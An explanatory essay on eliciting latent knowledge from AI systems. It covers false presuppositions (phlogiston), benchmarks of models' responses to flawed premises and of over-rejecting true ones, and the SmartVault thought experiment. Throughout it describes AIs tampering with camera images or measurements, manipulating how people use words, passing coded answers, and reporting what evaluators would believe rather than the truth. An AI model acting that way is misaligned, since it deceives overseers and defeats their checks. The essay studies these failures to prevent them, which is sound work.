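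The lack of a variable for a term in an AI's world model doesn't show that the term fails to refer. An AI might, for example, predict elections without representing individual preferences. To show that "preference" fails to refer, as "phlogiston" does, someone would have to show that nothing in people does enough of what we attribute to preferences, or that nothing of the right kind explains the behaviour we call choosing.

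On Kitcher's account, a truthful AI, like a human simulator, has to understand the asker, because a word's reference can depend on what the asker intends. The AI needs Priestley's intentions to identify the gas he means, and then its own knowledge of chemistry to say what the gas does. If it used his beliefs for the second step, it would only repeat his theory. Developers can't easily train an AI to use its knowledge of the asker only for the first step, because it could use the same knowledge for both.

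Iikawa and Sasaki's *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* proposes that relevant future theorists help determine what a natural kind term refers to. If an AI counts as such a theorist, its classifications could help determine what our words mean now. This is reasonable when the AI has discovered a structure that our samples share, as chemists did with water, but dangerous when past use leaves several readings open, because the AI could then influence the usage that is supposed to make its answers correct.

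Suppose an AI tells the islanders that exactly three aves flew over, when three gulls and an aeroplane did. It could then arrange for them to see their first aeroplane on the ground, so that they would decide aeroplanes aren't aves and agree that the answer had been right. If the AI had said "four", it could have shown them an aeroplane in flight first, so that they would count aeroplanes as aves. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman restricts his view to changes that people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons, which would exclude a change made for convenience. It is less clear that this restriction would exclude the islanders' change, since they would be responding sensibly to what they saw, and only the AI would know that it had chosen the order. Developers can prevent this manipulation by judging the answer by the readings that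 were open when the islanders asked. On that standard, both "exactly three" and "exactly four" were undecided, whatever the islanders said later.

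## What should the AI say when a term refers to nothing?

Suppose a phlogiston chemist asks an AI that knows modern chemistry, "How much phlogiston does a kilogram of charcoal release when it burns?" He means the substance itself and not a gas he has collected in a jar, so his word refers to nothing. The AI could still reply in at least six ways:

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Calculate with the old theory | "About 970 grams." |
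| Follow Bertrand Russell's analysis | "None." |
| Follow P. F. Strawson's analysis | "No answer to that question is true or false." |
| Correct the presupposition | "Phlogiston doesn't exist. Charcoal burns by combining with oxygen." |
| Repair the question | "It takes up about 2.7 kilograms of oxygen." |
| Answer each reading | "If you mean what burning takes from the air, 2.7 kilograms of oxygen. If you mean the heat it gives off, about 33 megajoules." |

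The first figure holds if the charcoal leaves 30 grams of ash and the chemist counts everything else as phlogiston. The oxygen and heat figures are for pure carbon. When carbon burns completely, each atom joins two oxygen atoms, so 12 grams of carbon take up 32 grams of oxygen, and a kilogram takes up about 2.7 kilograms.

A human simulator would tell the chemist "970 grams". This is false, though the AI could truthfully say that phlogiston theory implies it. The choice among the other answers depends on what the question presupposes.

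### The logic of presupposition

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls projection the hallmark of presuppositions, meaning that they survive when we negate a sentence or turn it into a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. So do "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" The claim that the knave is a thief does not survive negation.

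For Gottlob Frege, as *Entailment, Presupposition, and Implicature* explains, a presupposition has to be true before the sentence or its negation can be true or false. If A presupposes B, then:

if A is true, B is true

if A is false, B is true

So if B is false, A is neither true nor false. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) distinguishes this relation from a broader, pragmatic one, which concerns what we can presume about a speaker. Someone who denies that Fred knows the earth moves still seems to accept that the earth moves. Similarly, if the chemist asks whether charcoal releases more phlogiston than sulphur does, he will take either "yes" or "no" as agreement that both release some.

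### Is "none" a true answer?

Russell argued in 1905 that "The F is G" asserts that there is exactly one F and that it is G:

∃x [F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x)]

On this analysis, "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king. "The phlogiston in this charcoal weighs 970 grams" is also false, whatever weight we put in, because phlogiston does not exist. The true answer to the chemist's question is then "None."

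But this true answer could mislead him. He believes that ash contains no phlogiston because it has already burned, so he may wrongly conclude that charcoal, like ash, can't turn the powder of a burnt metal back into metal.

Strawson replied to Russell in 1950 that someone who talks about the king of France presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is one. If there is no king, what they say is neither true nor false. On this view, "none" is no truer than "970 grams" if it means that the charcoal releases zero grams of a real substance. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* gives an example that is awkward for Strawson. "The King of France is sitting in that chair" seems plainly false, perhaps because we can look at the chair. "The phlogiston from this charcoal is in that jar" may seem false for the same reason.

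The dispute between Russell and Strawson matters less for answering the chemist than for the theory of meaning. Both agree that no positive number is a true answer, and on either view the chemist learns why only if the AI tells him that phlogiston doesn't exist.

Refusing to call anything true or false can also discard useful information. Suppose Joseph Priestley asks whether the dephlogisticated air in his jar makes a candle burn brighter, or whether it puts the candle out. Both questions presuppose that the gas is air without phlogiston, which is false, so a three-valued logic could count "yes" as neither true nor false in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition* describes a four-valued alternative that records the content and the presupposition separately, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Yes" to the first question gets ⟨1, 0⟩, and "yes" to the second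 gets ⟨0, 0⟩. An AI could tell Priestley that the candle will burn brighter and that his theory of the gas is wrong.

### Marking the answers

Developers who want to train an AI to follow one of these policies need a way to mark its answers. They can mark the old theory's number by asking what a phlogiston chemist would calculate, but this measures only how well the AI knows the chemist's beliefs. "None" is right if no phlogiston leaves the charcoal, but an AI that believed in phlogiston and thought that charcoal had none would earn the same mark. Strawson's answer requires a third label, besides "true" and "false", that is correct only when the presupposition fails.

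A correction must identify a false assumption that the question actually makes, and anything the AI puts in its place must be true. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle flawed requests for recommendations, gives 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 for an imprecise diagnosis and 0 for an irrelevant one. On a scale like this, "phlogiston doesn't exist" would score higher than a vague complaint about the question.

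*ASQA* (2022) offers a template for the policy of answering each reading. It started from 6,790 ambiguous questions, each with two to six more precise versions and a short answer to each version. A marker can check whether a paragraph covers them all. To check an answer about phlogiston this way, someone would first have to decide which readings to include.

Now suppose that the developers reward only "yes", "no" or a number. A correction then earns nothing, so the AI does best by giving the number that its markers expect. Phlogiston chemists would train it to say "970 grams". Consistency between answers wouldn't help either. If the chemist asks whether charcoal contains more phlogiston than ash, an AI that agreed with Strawson would give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0 each, since neither is true. The consistency term in Contrast-Consistent Search would then be:

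[0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1

A confident "yes" has a loss of zero, so this objective favours accepting the false presupposition over rejecting it.

One remedy is to let the translation map c return an extra value, ∅, for states that contain nothing of the kind to measure. If the AI is 99 per cent confident that phlogiston doesn't exist, then P(c(s) = ∅ | o) = 0.99, and the honest answer is to correct the assumption that it does. The AI must not use ∅ merely because it lacks a variable. Friedl and colleagues note that honesty is hard to define in that case.

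### Does a repaired question change the subject?

Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to replace a defective concept. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he called the replacement an explication and set four criteria for it. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most uses, have exact rules, and be fruitful, meaning that it supports many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Zoologists, for instance, replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one that allowed more generalisations.

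"Takes up oxygen" does fairly well as a replacement for "releases phlogiston":

- **Similarity:** it covers the same processes as the old phrase, but the direction is wrong, because the oxygen goes in and phlogiston was supposed to come out.
- **Exactness:** chemists can weigh oxygen. They still have to specify that the carbon burns completely, because if it burns only to carbon monoxide it takes up half as much, about 1.3 kilograms.
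- **Fruitfulness:** the same theory predicts that the charcoal will produce about 3.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and it explains why metals gain weight when they burn.
- **Simplicity:** the replacement involves a single element.

The AI has to replace the whole phrase "releases phlogiston" with "consumes oxygen". If it replaced only the noun, it would say that a kilogram of charcoal releases 2.7 kilograms of oxygen, which is false. Answering only "2.7 kilograms" would be just as bad, because the chemist would think the charcoal had released more than its own weight in phlogiston.

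Heat is another candidate. It does leave the charcoal, and physicists can measure it exactly, but it isn't a substance with a weight. Carnap's criteria don't clearly decide between heat and oxygen, and he didn't expect them to, because he thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false. Developers can therefore mark the figure of 2.7 kilograms as right or wrong once the AI has chosen a question, but they need a separate standard for judging that choice.

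Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need more specialised tools.

Who is right depends on why the chemist asked. If he wants to know how much air his furnace needs, the oxygen figure helps him. If he wants to know the weight of the substance he believes in, Strawson's objection succeeds, and no figure for oxygen or heat will answer his question. In both cases, the AI can avoid misleading him by first saying that phlogiston doesn't exist and only then answering a different question.

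### What language models do

Researchers first studied false presuppositions in questions that people asked for their own reasons. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, traced about 21 per cent of the unanswerable questions in a collection of web searches to presuppositions that nobody could verify. Participants in their user study preferred replies that explained the failed presupposition. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions in 25 per cent of questions from online forums. The systems they tested were moderately good at finding a presupposition but struggled to judge whether it was true. Another early dataset, (QA)², drew on search-engine queries. According to *PreWoMe* (2023), it has 570 evaluation questions, half of them with false presuppositions.

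*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions had a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, questioned the premise or declined to answer in 53 per cent of these cases.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained much less than the models they came from. Across all types of unanswerable question, abstention fell from 66 to 46 per cent in one and from 71 to 43 per cent in the other, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The researchers suspect that the drop in abstention is partly due to rewards for verifiably correct answers, which give credit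 only for a definite answer. But when they isolated the training stage that uses these rewards in another family of models, average abstention fell by only one or two percentage points, so that stage can't explain most of the drop.

More recent reasoning models still often fail to challenge false claims. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five levels of presupposition, from neutral questions to demands for an article proving the claim. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent, but the models left 26 to 42 per cent of false claims unchallenged. At the strongest level, the failure rate rose to between 37 and 70 per cent.

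An AI may also be less likely to object to a premise that contains something it can use in an answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four models arithmetic problems with an unsupported premise. When the premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information from which to calculate a total in dollars. When the premise was that he sold each item for $3, it multiplied and answered $42. Across the four models, including a usable number in the premise lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points. Madiraju points out that this may be reasonable, because a cooperative listener often accepts a premise for the sake of the question and nobody had told the models to reject any. Similarly, if a chemist asked how much phlogiston is in a kilogram of charcoal, "given that charcoal is 97 per cent phlogiston", 970 grams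 might be a fair answer to that conditional question.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) comes closest to testing reference failure. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real expressions into more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept those that never appeared in a huge collection of text. Six models treated an invented item as real in 16.2 per cent of replies when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. On a smaller set of terms, the rates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2.8 and 35 per cent. So a model can deny that something exists when asked directly and still describe it when the question assumes it exists.

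This doesn't show that models recognise empty terms. How often they abstained on invented items correlated strongly (0.755) with how often they abstained on rare but real ones, so they may be reacting to unfamiliar words. If so, the result may not carry over to "phlogiston", which is a familiar word with plenty of coherent writing about it. Some of the invented terms may also not be empty. "Levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real kind of skin inflammation, and a doctor could make sense of it.

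Training models to object more often has a cost. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. In one test on cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 per cent of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. Only about 13 of 100 real user questions contained a false presupposition, so Wang and colleagues weighted their 1-to-5 marks accordingly:

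overall score = 0.13 × (mark on false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (mark on true ones)

By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. The weights count both errors as equally bad per question, which may be wrong in medicine, where false presuppositions may also be more common.

Some models do usually object to nonsensical questions, though. The evaluation platform Arena reports results on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 such questions written in professional language. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of clear objections, at 2 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 91 per cent. This gap suggests that training can make a large difference. Even the better models in these results are no longer the newest.

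These benchmarks also reward different policies. Suppose an AI says that phlogiston doesn't exist and then gives the figure for oxygen. AbstentionBench counts this as a success because its rules allow an answer under a corrected premise. BullshitBench gives full marks only to a model that declines to engage, so the same reply might earn partial credit. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, also accepts a reply that uses the correct premise without mentioning the correction. That is harmless when the user can spot the correction by looking at the image, but the chemist can't tell what the AI has substituted for phlogiston.

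### When the questioners don't know

In all these tests, somebody decided in advance which presuppositions were false. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt that gives the judge the false presupposition, the correct information and the model's reply. The AbstentionBench judge also receives a label indicating whether the model should have abstained. This is a sensible way to test whether a model contradicts a user who is wrong about something other people know. But a human simulator that reports what informed people believe could get full marks, because informed people already know that phlogiston doesn't exist.

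A superhuman AI might one day say that a term we rely on refers to nothing, and judges would have no label to check that claim against. They would then penalise a true denial if they disbelieved it, as sixteenth-century evaluators would have penalised advice against bloodletting. But if they rewarded every surprising denial, they would encourage current models' habit of rejecting true presuppositions.

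A repaired answer can give the asker something to check. Even if the chemist still believed in phlogiston, he could burn the charcoal in a closed vessel, collect the gas and find that it weighs more than the charcoal did. If the AI said that preferences don't exist, it would have to offer a replacement that predicts people's choices better than preferences do. Even then, the replacement's success wouldn't by itself show that people have no preferences.

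## Why might an AI report what people would conclude?

Developers usually reward an AI's answers when people judge them correct. An AI can earn this reward by reporting what it has worked out about the world, or by predicting what people will judge correct. As long as people judge well, both policies produce the same answers, so the reward doesn't determine which one the AI learns.

### Two reporters in the SmartVault

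The AI that guards the diamond contains a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake therefore gets as high a rating as one that stops the thief.

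Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video. They add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no" while the video shows a diamond, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

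The simplest way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything and any tampering is obvious. People answer questions about these cases, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault and people can no longer follow what is happening.

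Two very different reporters would get perfect scores. The direct translator maps the predictor's conclusions into human concepts. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would infer from them. Once the stronger AI finds a way to hide a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If training has produced the human simulator, the search will favour plans that fool people, just as it did without a reporter.

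Predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it can copy them. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels have no such mistakes, because even perfect labels don't distinguish the two reporters.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a common hope among machine learning researchers that a capable enough model will generalise from easy questions by honestly reporting its beliefs. This is plausible, because the model already understands the situation and only has to put it into words. But if its task involves predicting people, it has also done much of the work of predicting their answers, so it might report those instead.

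### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that the strategy might then produce. The builder can object that the case is impossible, but not that it is merely unlikely, because the researchers want a strategy that works however capable the AI becomes.

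Training on easy questions fails to rule out the human simulator, so the builder suggests that a trusted person should operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the results himself. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows that he has, and labels the case accordingly. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while a direct translator can get it right.

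The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. Checking every possibility exactly would take too much computation, so this reporter makes the best inference it can using human knowledge. It misses the operator's trick only if the predictor does too, and in that case the direct translator also fails. The training data therefore give the direct translator no advantage. Later, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The reporter would report the diamond as safe, because even the most thorough person would think so.

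The builder can improve the labels further by giving people AI assistants or better models of the world. Christiano and colleagues find counterexamples to these strategies too, so they also consider penalties that depend on how a reporter works.

Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only a rule for each human concept, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole human world model. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the rules may become longer as the AI's model grows more detailed. If the AI's model is large enough, the human simulator could be simpler.

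Penalising computation is more promising because the predictor has already computed what is happening. The direct translator may be able to look up the answer, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to reach one. The penalty helps only if imitating human reasoning on the training questions takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, while translating takes more as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever choice of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

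Developers could also penalise a reporter for using conclusions that the predictor reaches late. If a robber steals the diamond and his fake screen later tears, a direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will show the tear. But a very competent robber might first make sure that the camera will always show a diamond, and only then decide whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond will be stolen, so the penalty favours the human simulator, which can answer "safe" immediately.

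### Why the human's answer may be simpler

Christiano's simple model of the human and the AI shows what the human simulator computes. For a question q and a video ω, it gives the answer that a person would reach by ideal reasoning from their own world model:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The person considers the histories s that could have produced the video ω, weighs them by their probability P, and puts the result into words. The intended answer is instead the AI's own inference about what produced the video, translated using the map c.

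Both answers need the same function, Answer, to turn human states into words. HumanAnswer also needs P and O, while the intended answer needs c, which specifies how the AI's states correspond to human ones. People form their world models partly by looking for simple explanations of what they see, which may keep P and O short, but no similar process keeps c short.

Suppose that, given what the AI already knows, P and O take 1,000 bits to describe and c takes 10,000. A learning method that halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit would favour HumanAnswer by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. These lengths are illustrative, and c could be the shorter one. The AI's model and c together imply most of the human's model, so learning c might also be an efficient way to learn about people. Christiano is not very confident that HumanAnswer is simpler.

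### A reasonable conclusion from a fake image

Suppose the owner gives a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being in the vault before he looks at the screen. If it is there, he is sure that the camera will show it. If it is gone, he gives a probability of 0.001 to somebody having faked an image of it. He then sees the diamond on the screen. By Bayes' rule, he should believe that it is there with probability:

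0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99995

The AI has inferred from other evidence that a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera. It gives this a probability of 0.98. The honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is "no", but HumanAnswer is "yes".

Let REAL be the state in the owner's model in which the diamond is there, and FAKE the state in which it is gone and the image is false. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the matching states in the AI's model. The human simulator translates between the models indirectly. It takes one of the AI's states, works out what the camera would show, and then asks what a person would infer:

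c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The camera shows the same image in both of the AI's states, so the indirect map c* can't tell them apart:

| AI's state | Camera image | Intended map c | Indirect map c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | diamond | REAL | REAL 0.99995, FAKE 0.00005 |
| FAKE′ | diamond | FAKE | REAL 0.99995, FAKE 0.00005 |

If the AI revised its probability of a fake from 0.98 to 0.02, the honest answer would change to "yes". HumanAnswer would be "yes" in both cases, because it depends on the image and not on what the AI believes about the vault.

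The owner has the vocabulary to describe what happened, since his model includes faked images and "the diamond is gone" translates easily. His reasoning is also sound. If his probabilities match the true frequencies, he will be wrong only about once in every 19,000 times he sees the diamond on the screen.

But those frequencies may not last once an AI is searching for plans that look good on camera. If it fakes the image whenever it fails to protect the diamond, the chance of a good image when the diamond is gone is 1, not the owner's 0.001. The image is then no evidence that the diamond is safe, and his probability that it is should go back to 0.95. If the thieves also become so skilled that the AI can stop only one in ten, his probability should be 0.1. A human simulator that keeps the owner's old figures will still answer "yes" with a probability of 0.99995.

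### What correct feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues set out to prove what feedback can and can't achieve. They use the term "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. Their theorems concern robustly capable agents, meaning agents that adopt the best policy for earning their reward however the probabilities in the environment change. For example, suppose the wind gauge at a weather station jams and always shows "no wind". A robustly capable agent rewarded for being right about the weather would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

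Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answers of a capable, well-informed agent are also true. They start from an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which adapts nearly perfectly to such changes must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Suppose the agent observes enough to settle a question, so that an accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1. If the agent's own probabilities are off by less than one half, it gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is true. If developers could reward exactly the true answers, they would also be rewarding honesty.

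Real evaluators make mistakes, and Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn to predict these mistakes, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. Let D be the agent's answer and E the answer that the evaluator believes. The reward is:

U = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

If the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth, giving the evaluator's answer earns more reward. A robustly capable agent always chooses the policy that earns the most reward, so it gives an answer it believes to be false.

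Random mistakes in the labels need not teach an agent to report what people would conclude. If an evaluator mislabels one case in ten at random, the true answer is still the best guess about the label. But if the evaluator believes every fake image, the agent can learn to answer "safe" whenever it expects the image to convince the evaluator.

The main theorem assumes only that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, so it applies even if the evaluator makes none during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to tell correct code from faulty code using an engineer's labels. All the labels are right, but the engineer would miss some subtle faults in code designed to deceive her. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers for all the training code. An evaluation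 simulator, which always aims to give the engineer's verdict, is therefore as successful in training as an honest agent. If the training strategy doesn't favor one successful agent over another, it may produce either. On the deceptive code, the evaluation simulator would repeat the engineer's mistakes.

This shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, since a strategy that may produce any successful agent may produce a bad one. The title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore overstates the result. A strategy that examines the agent's internal workings, or that reliably favours simpler or faster reporters, need not be indifferent. But the theorem shows that developers can't solve the problem just by making their labels more accurate on the cases they can already judge.

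Economists have ways of rewarding honesty, but these don't solve the problem either. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. Scoring rules can reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities, but somebody has to compare the forecast with the outcome, which the SmartVault's owner may never learn. Friedl and colleagues also point out that an AI in use may receive no reward for its answers, so it needs to have learned to be honest without one.

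### Assumptions of the proofs

The proofs assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorems about honest answers and about predictable mistakes also require that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, and that the agent's answers affect its reward only directly. This last condition excludes an AI that earns its reward by changing what happens to the diamond, although other researchers have partly extended Richens and Everitt's result to such cases. The theorems hold for "almost all" environments that meet these conditions, so there may be exceptions.

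Friedl and colleagues assume a shared set of variables, and of their assumptions this one matters most for ontology mismatch. It sets aside what the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, calls the core difficulty: learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

An evaluation simulator seems harder to avoid when the AI's world model has no counterpart for the concept in a question. For example, developers might check an AI's answers about what voters want against a survey. If the AI's model has no counterpart for preferences, a reporter could still learn to predict the survey, but training couldn't find one that honestly translates the AI's own view.

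### The prize for better strategies

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training strategies that might produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it overcame all the counterexamples published by then, and the Center found further counterexamples to the winning ideas.

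Most of the proposals relied on finding a difference between the two reporters that training could reward. One such difference is that a direct translator's answers contain real information about the predictor's state. In the most popular prizewinning approach, developers train a second AI to use the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. They reward the reporter if its answers help the second AI.

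However, a reporter can pass on information without being honest. For example, it could use the choice between "yes" and "yes, it is" as a code. Developers could prevent this by allowing only fixed answers and checking that they are consistent. But the reporter could instead use as a code its answers to questions that a person watching the vault on video can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions wouldn't be enough, because whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant questions open.

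Another difference is that a human simulator's answers can change abruptly. For example, a robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then halve the time on each new attempt. By the tenth attempt he takes about two thousandths of a second, which is too fast for the camera to catch. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts and then says that the diamond is safe, although the situation has hardly changed. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers jump between similar internal states of the predictor. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answer has to jump as well.

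Developers could also use the reporter to test cause and effect. They would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to answer, for instance, that the door is open, then run the predictor forward and check whether the reporter's other answers make sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by checking one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it found any, it would read off the supposed change and simulate how a person would reason about an open door.

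A different approach starts with a predictor so simple that translating is easier than simulating a person, and makes it more capable in small steps. The reporter needs only a small update at each step, so it might stay honest. This fails if the predictor starts predicting in a new way. In the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor could track every cell or track "gliders", patterns that move across the grid, and there is no obvious method in between. When the predictor starts tracking gliders, adding a human simulator for that method may be easier than learning a new translation.

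The Alignment Research Center also answered several other proposals:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reject reporters that developers could easily adapt to predict people | A human simulator could be so scrambled that nobody could adapt it. |
| Let the reporter use only a few of the predictor's variables | Fewer variables may be enough to show what people will believe than to show what is true. |
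| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can reconstruct the video from it | The most efficient compression may keep only what a person would believe. |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model that reasons like a human | It could describe an imaginary world in which that model performs useful calculations. |
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Honesty in the simulations may not carry over to the real world. |
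| Train several reporters and keep those that agree | They may all be human simulators. |

These counterexamples describe networks that might exist, and many of them assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If that assumption is false for real systems, some of the rejected proposals might work, and even training on easy questions might be enough. The counterexamples show only that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work. Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a strategy could work even in the worst case.

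Some people would rather make human judges harder to fool. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers whether an AI could help people design new sensors or experiments that would reveal tampering. A human simulator, which reports what people would conclude, would have to account for each new sensor. But the Center is mainly interested in cases where people can't prevent an AI from making the new sensors give false readings too.

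Other proposals would train the reporter on answers from increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that it extends the series to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a better evaluator, H(M) with M greater than N, who can still be fooled. Developers could label each answer with its evaluator's number and then ask for a number far beyond N. But the reporter may have learned only how the labelled answers were produced, and no evaluator with the requested number produced any of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar method on simple sums. Asking for a stricter evaluator than any in training roughly halved how often a model accepted wrong answers.

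## Can present models be made to report what they know?

The counterexamples describe networks that might exist, but experiments can show how some existing networks behave. To tell whether a model has reported what it knows, researchers have to know what it knows, so they usually train the knowledge into the model or ask questions they can already answer. In nearly all of these experiments, the model and its testers share the concepts in the question. The results are therefore evidence about honesty, but they don't test whether a model can translate what it knows into concepts it doesn't share with the asker.

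### Models that err on cue

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained a set of "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly unless the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, in which case the models made systematic mistakes. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal states where the answers were truthful, and tested them where Bob's name made the answers false. A probe that had learned to track the model's output would have repeated the model's mistakes.

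They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The best probe used paired statements, as Contrast-Consistent Search does, but with correct labels. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's answers scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.5 with him, the probe would score about 0.86 with him. On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75 per cent of the gap, which would give a score of 0.8 in the same example.

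This is good news for training on easy questions, because the probes mostly generalised to the truth and not to what the model said. But the models could probably answer correctly before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes. The extra training may only have added a step that replaced the right answer late in the network, which would explain why the probes worked especially well in the middle layers. A model that learned to mislead people while it was learning the task might not separate the right answer from what it says as clearly. The questions also had ordinary answers that the researchers could check, so the probes never had to translate an unfamiliar concept.

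### Tampering with the evidence

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into a short computer program. The vault is a list containing an object called "Diamond", and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code that may change it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements so that they always succeed. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still succeed.

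The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 per cent of the untrusted examples, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10 per cent, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone, and the training data didn't identify these cases.

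One technique made use of failed tampering. If two measurements detect a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such disagreements, hoping it would also detect tampering that fooled all three measurements. This technique and three others beat the simple baselines on the diamond program. Roger and colleagues describe the gap between these techniques and a probe trained on the true answers as small in some places and large in another, so its size is unclear.

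The techniques did less well on other tasks. In stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. When the task was to decide whether code was correct or merely passed its tests, no technique beat the simple baselines. This task was the closest to a problem developers already have, although its prompts unrealistically included the tests.

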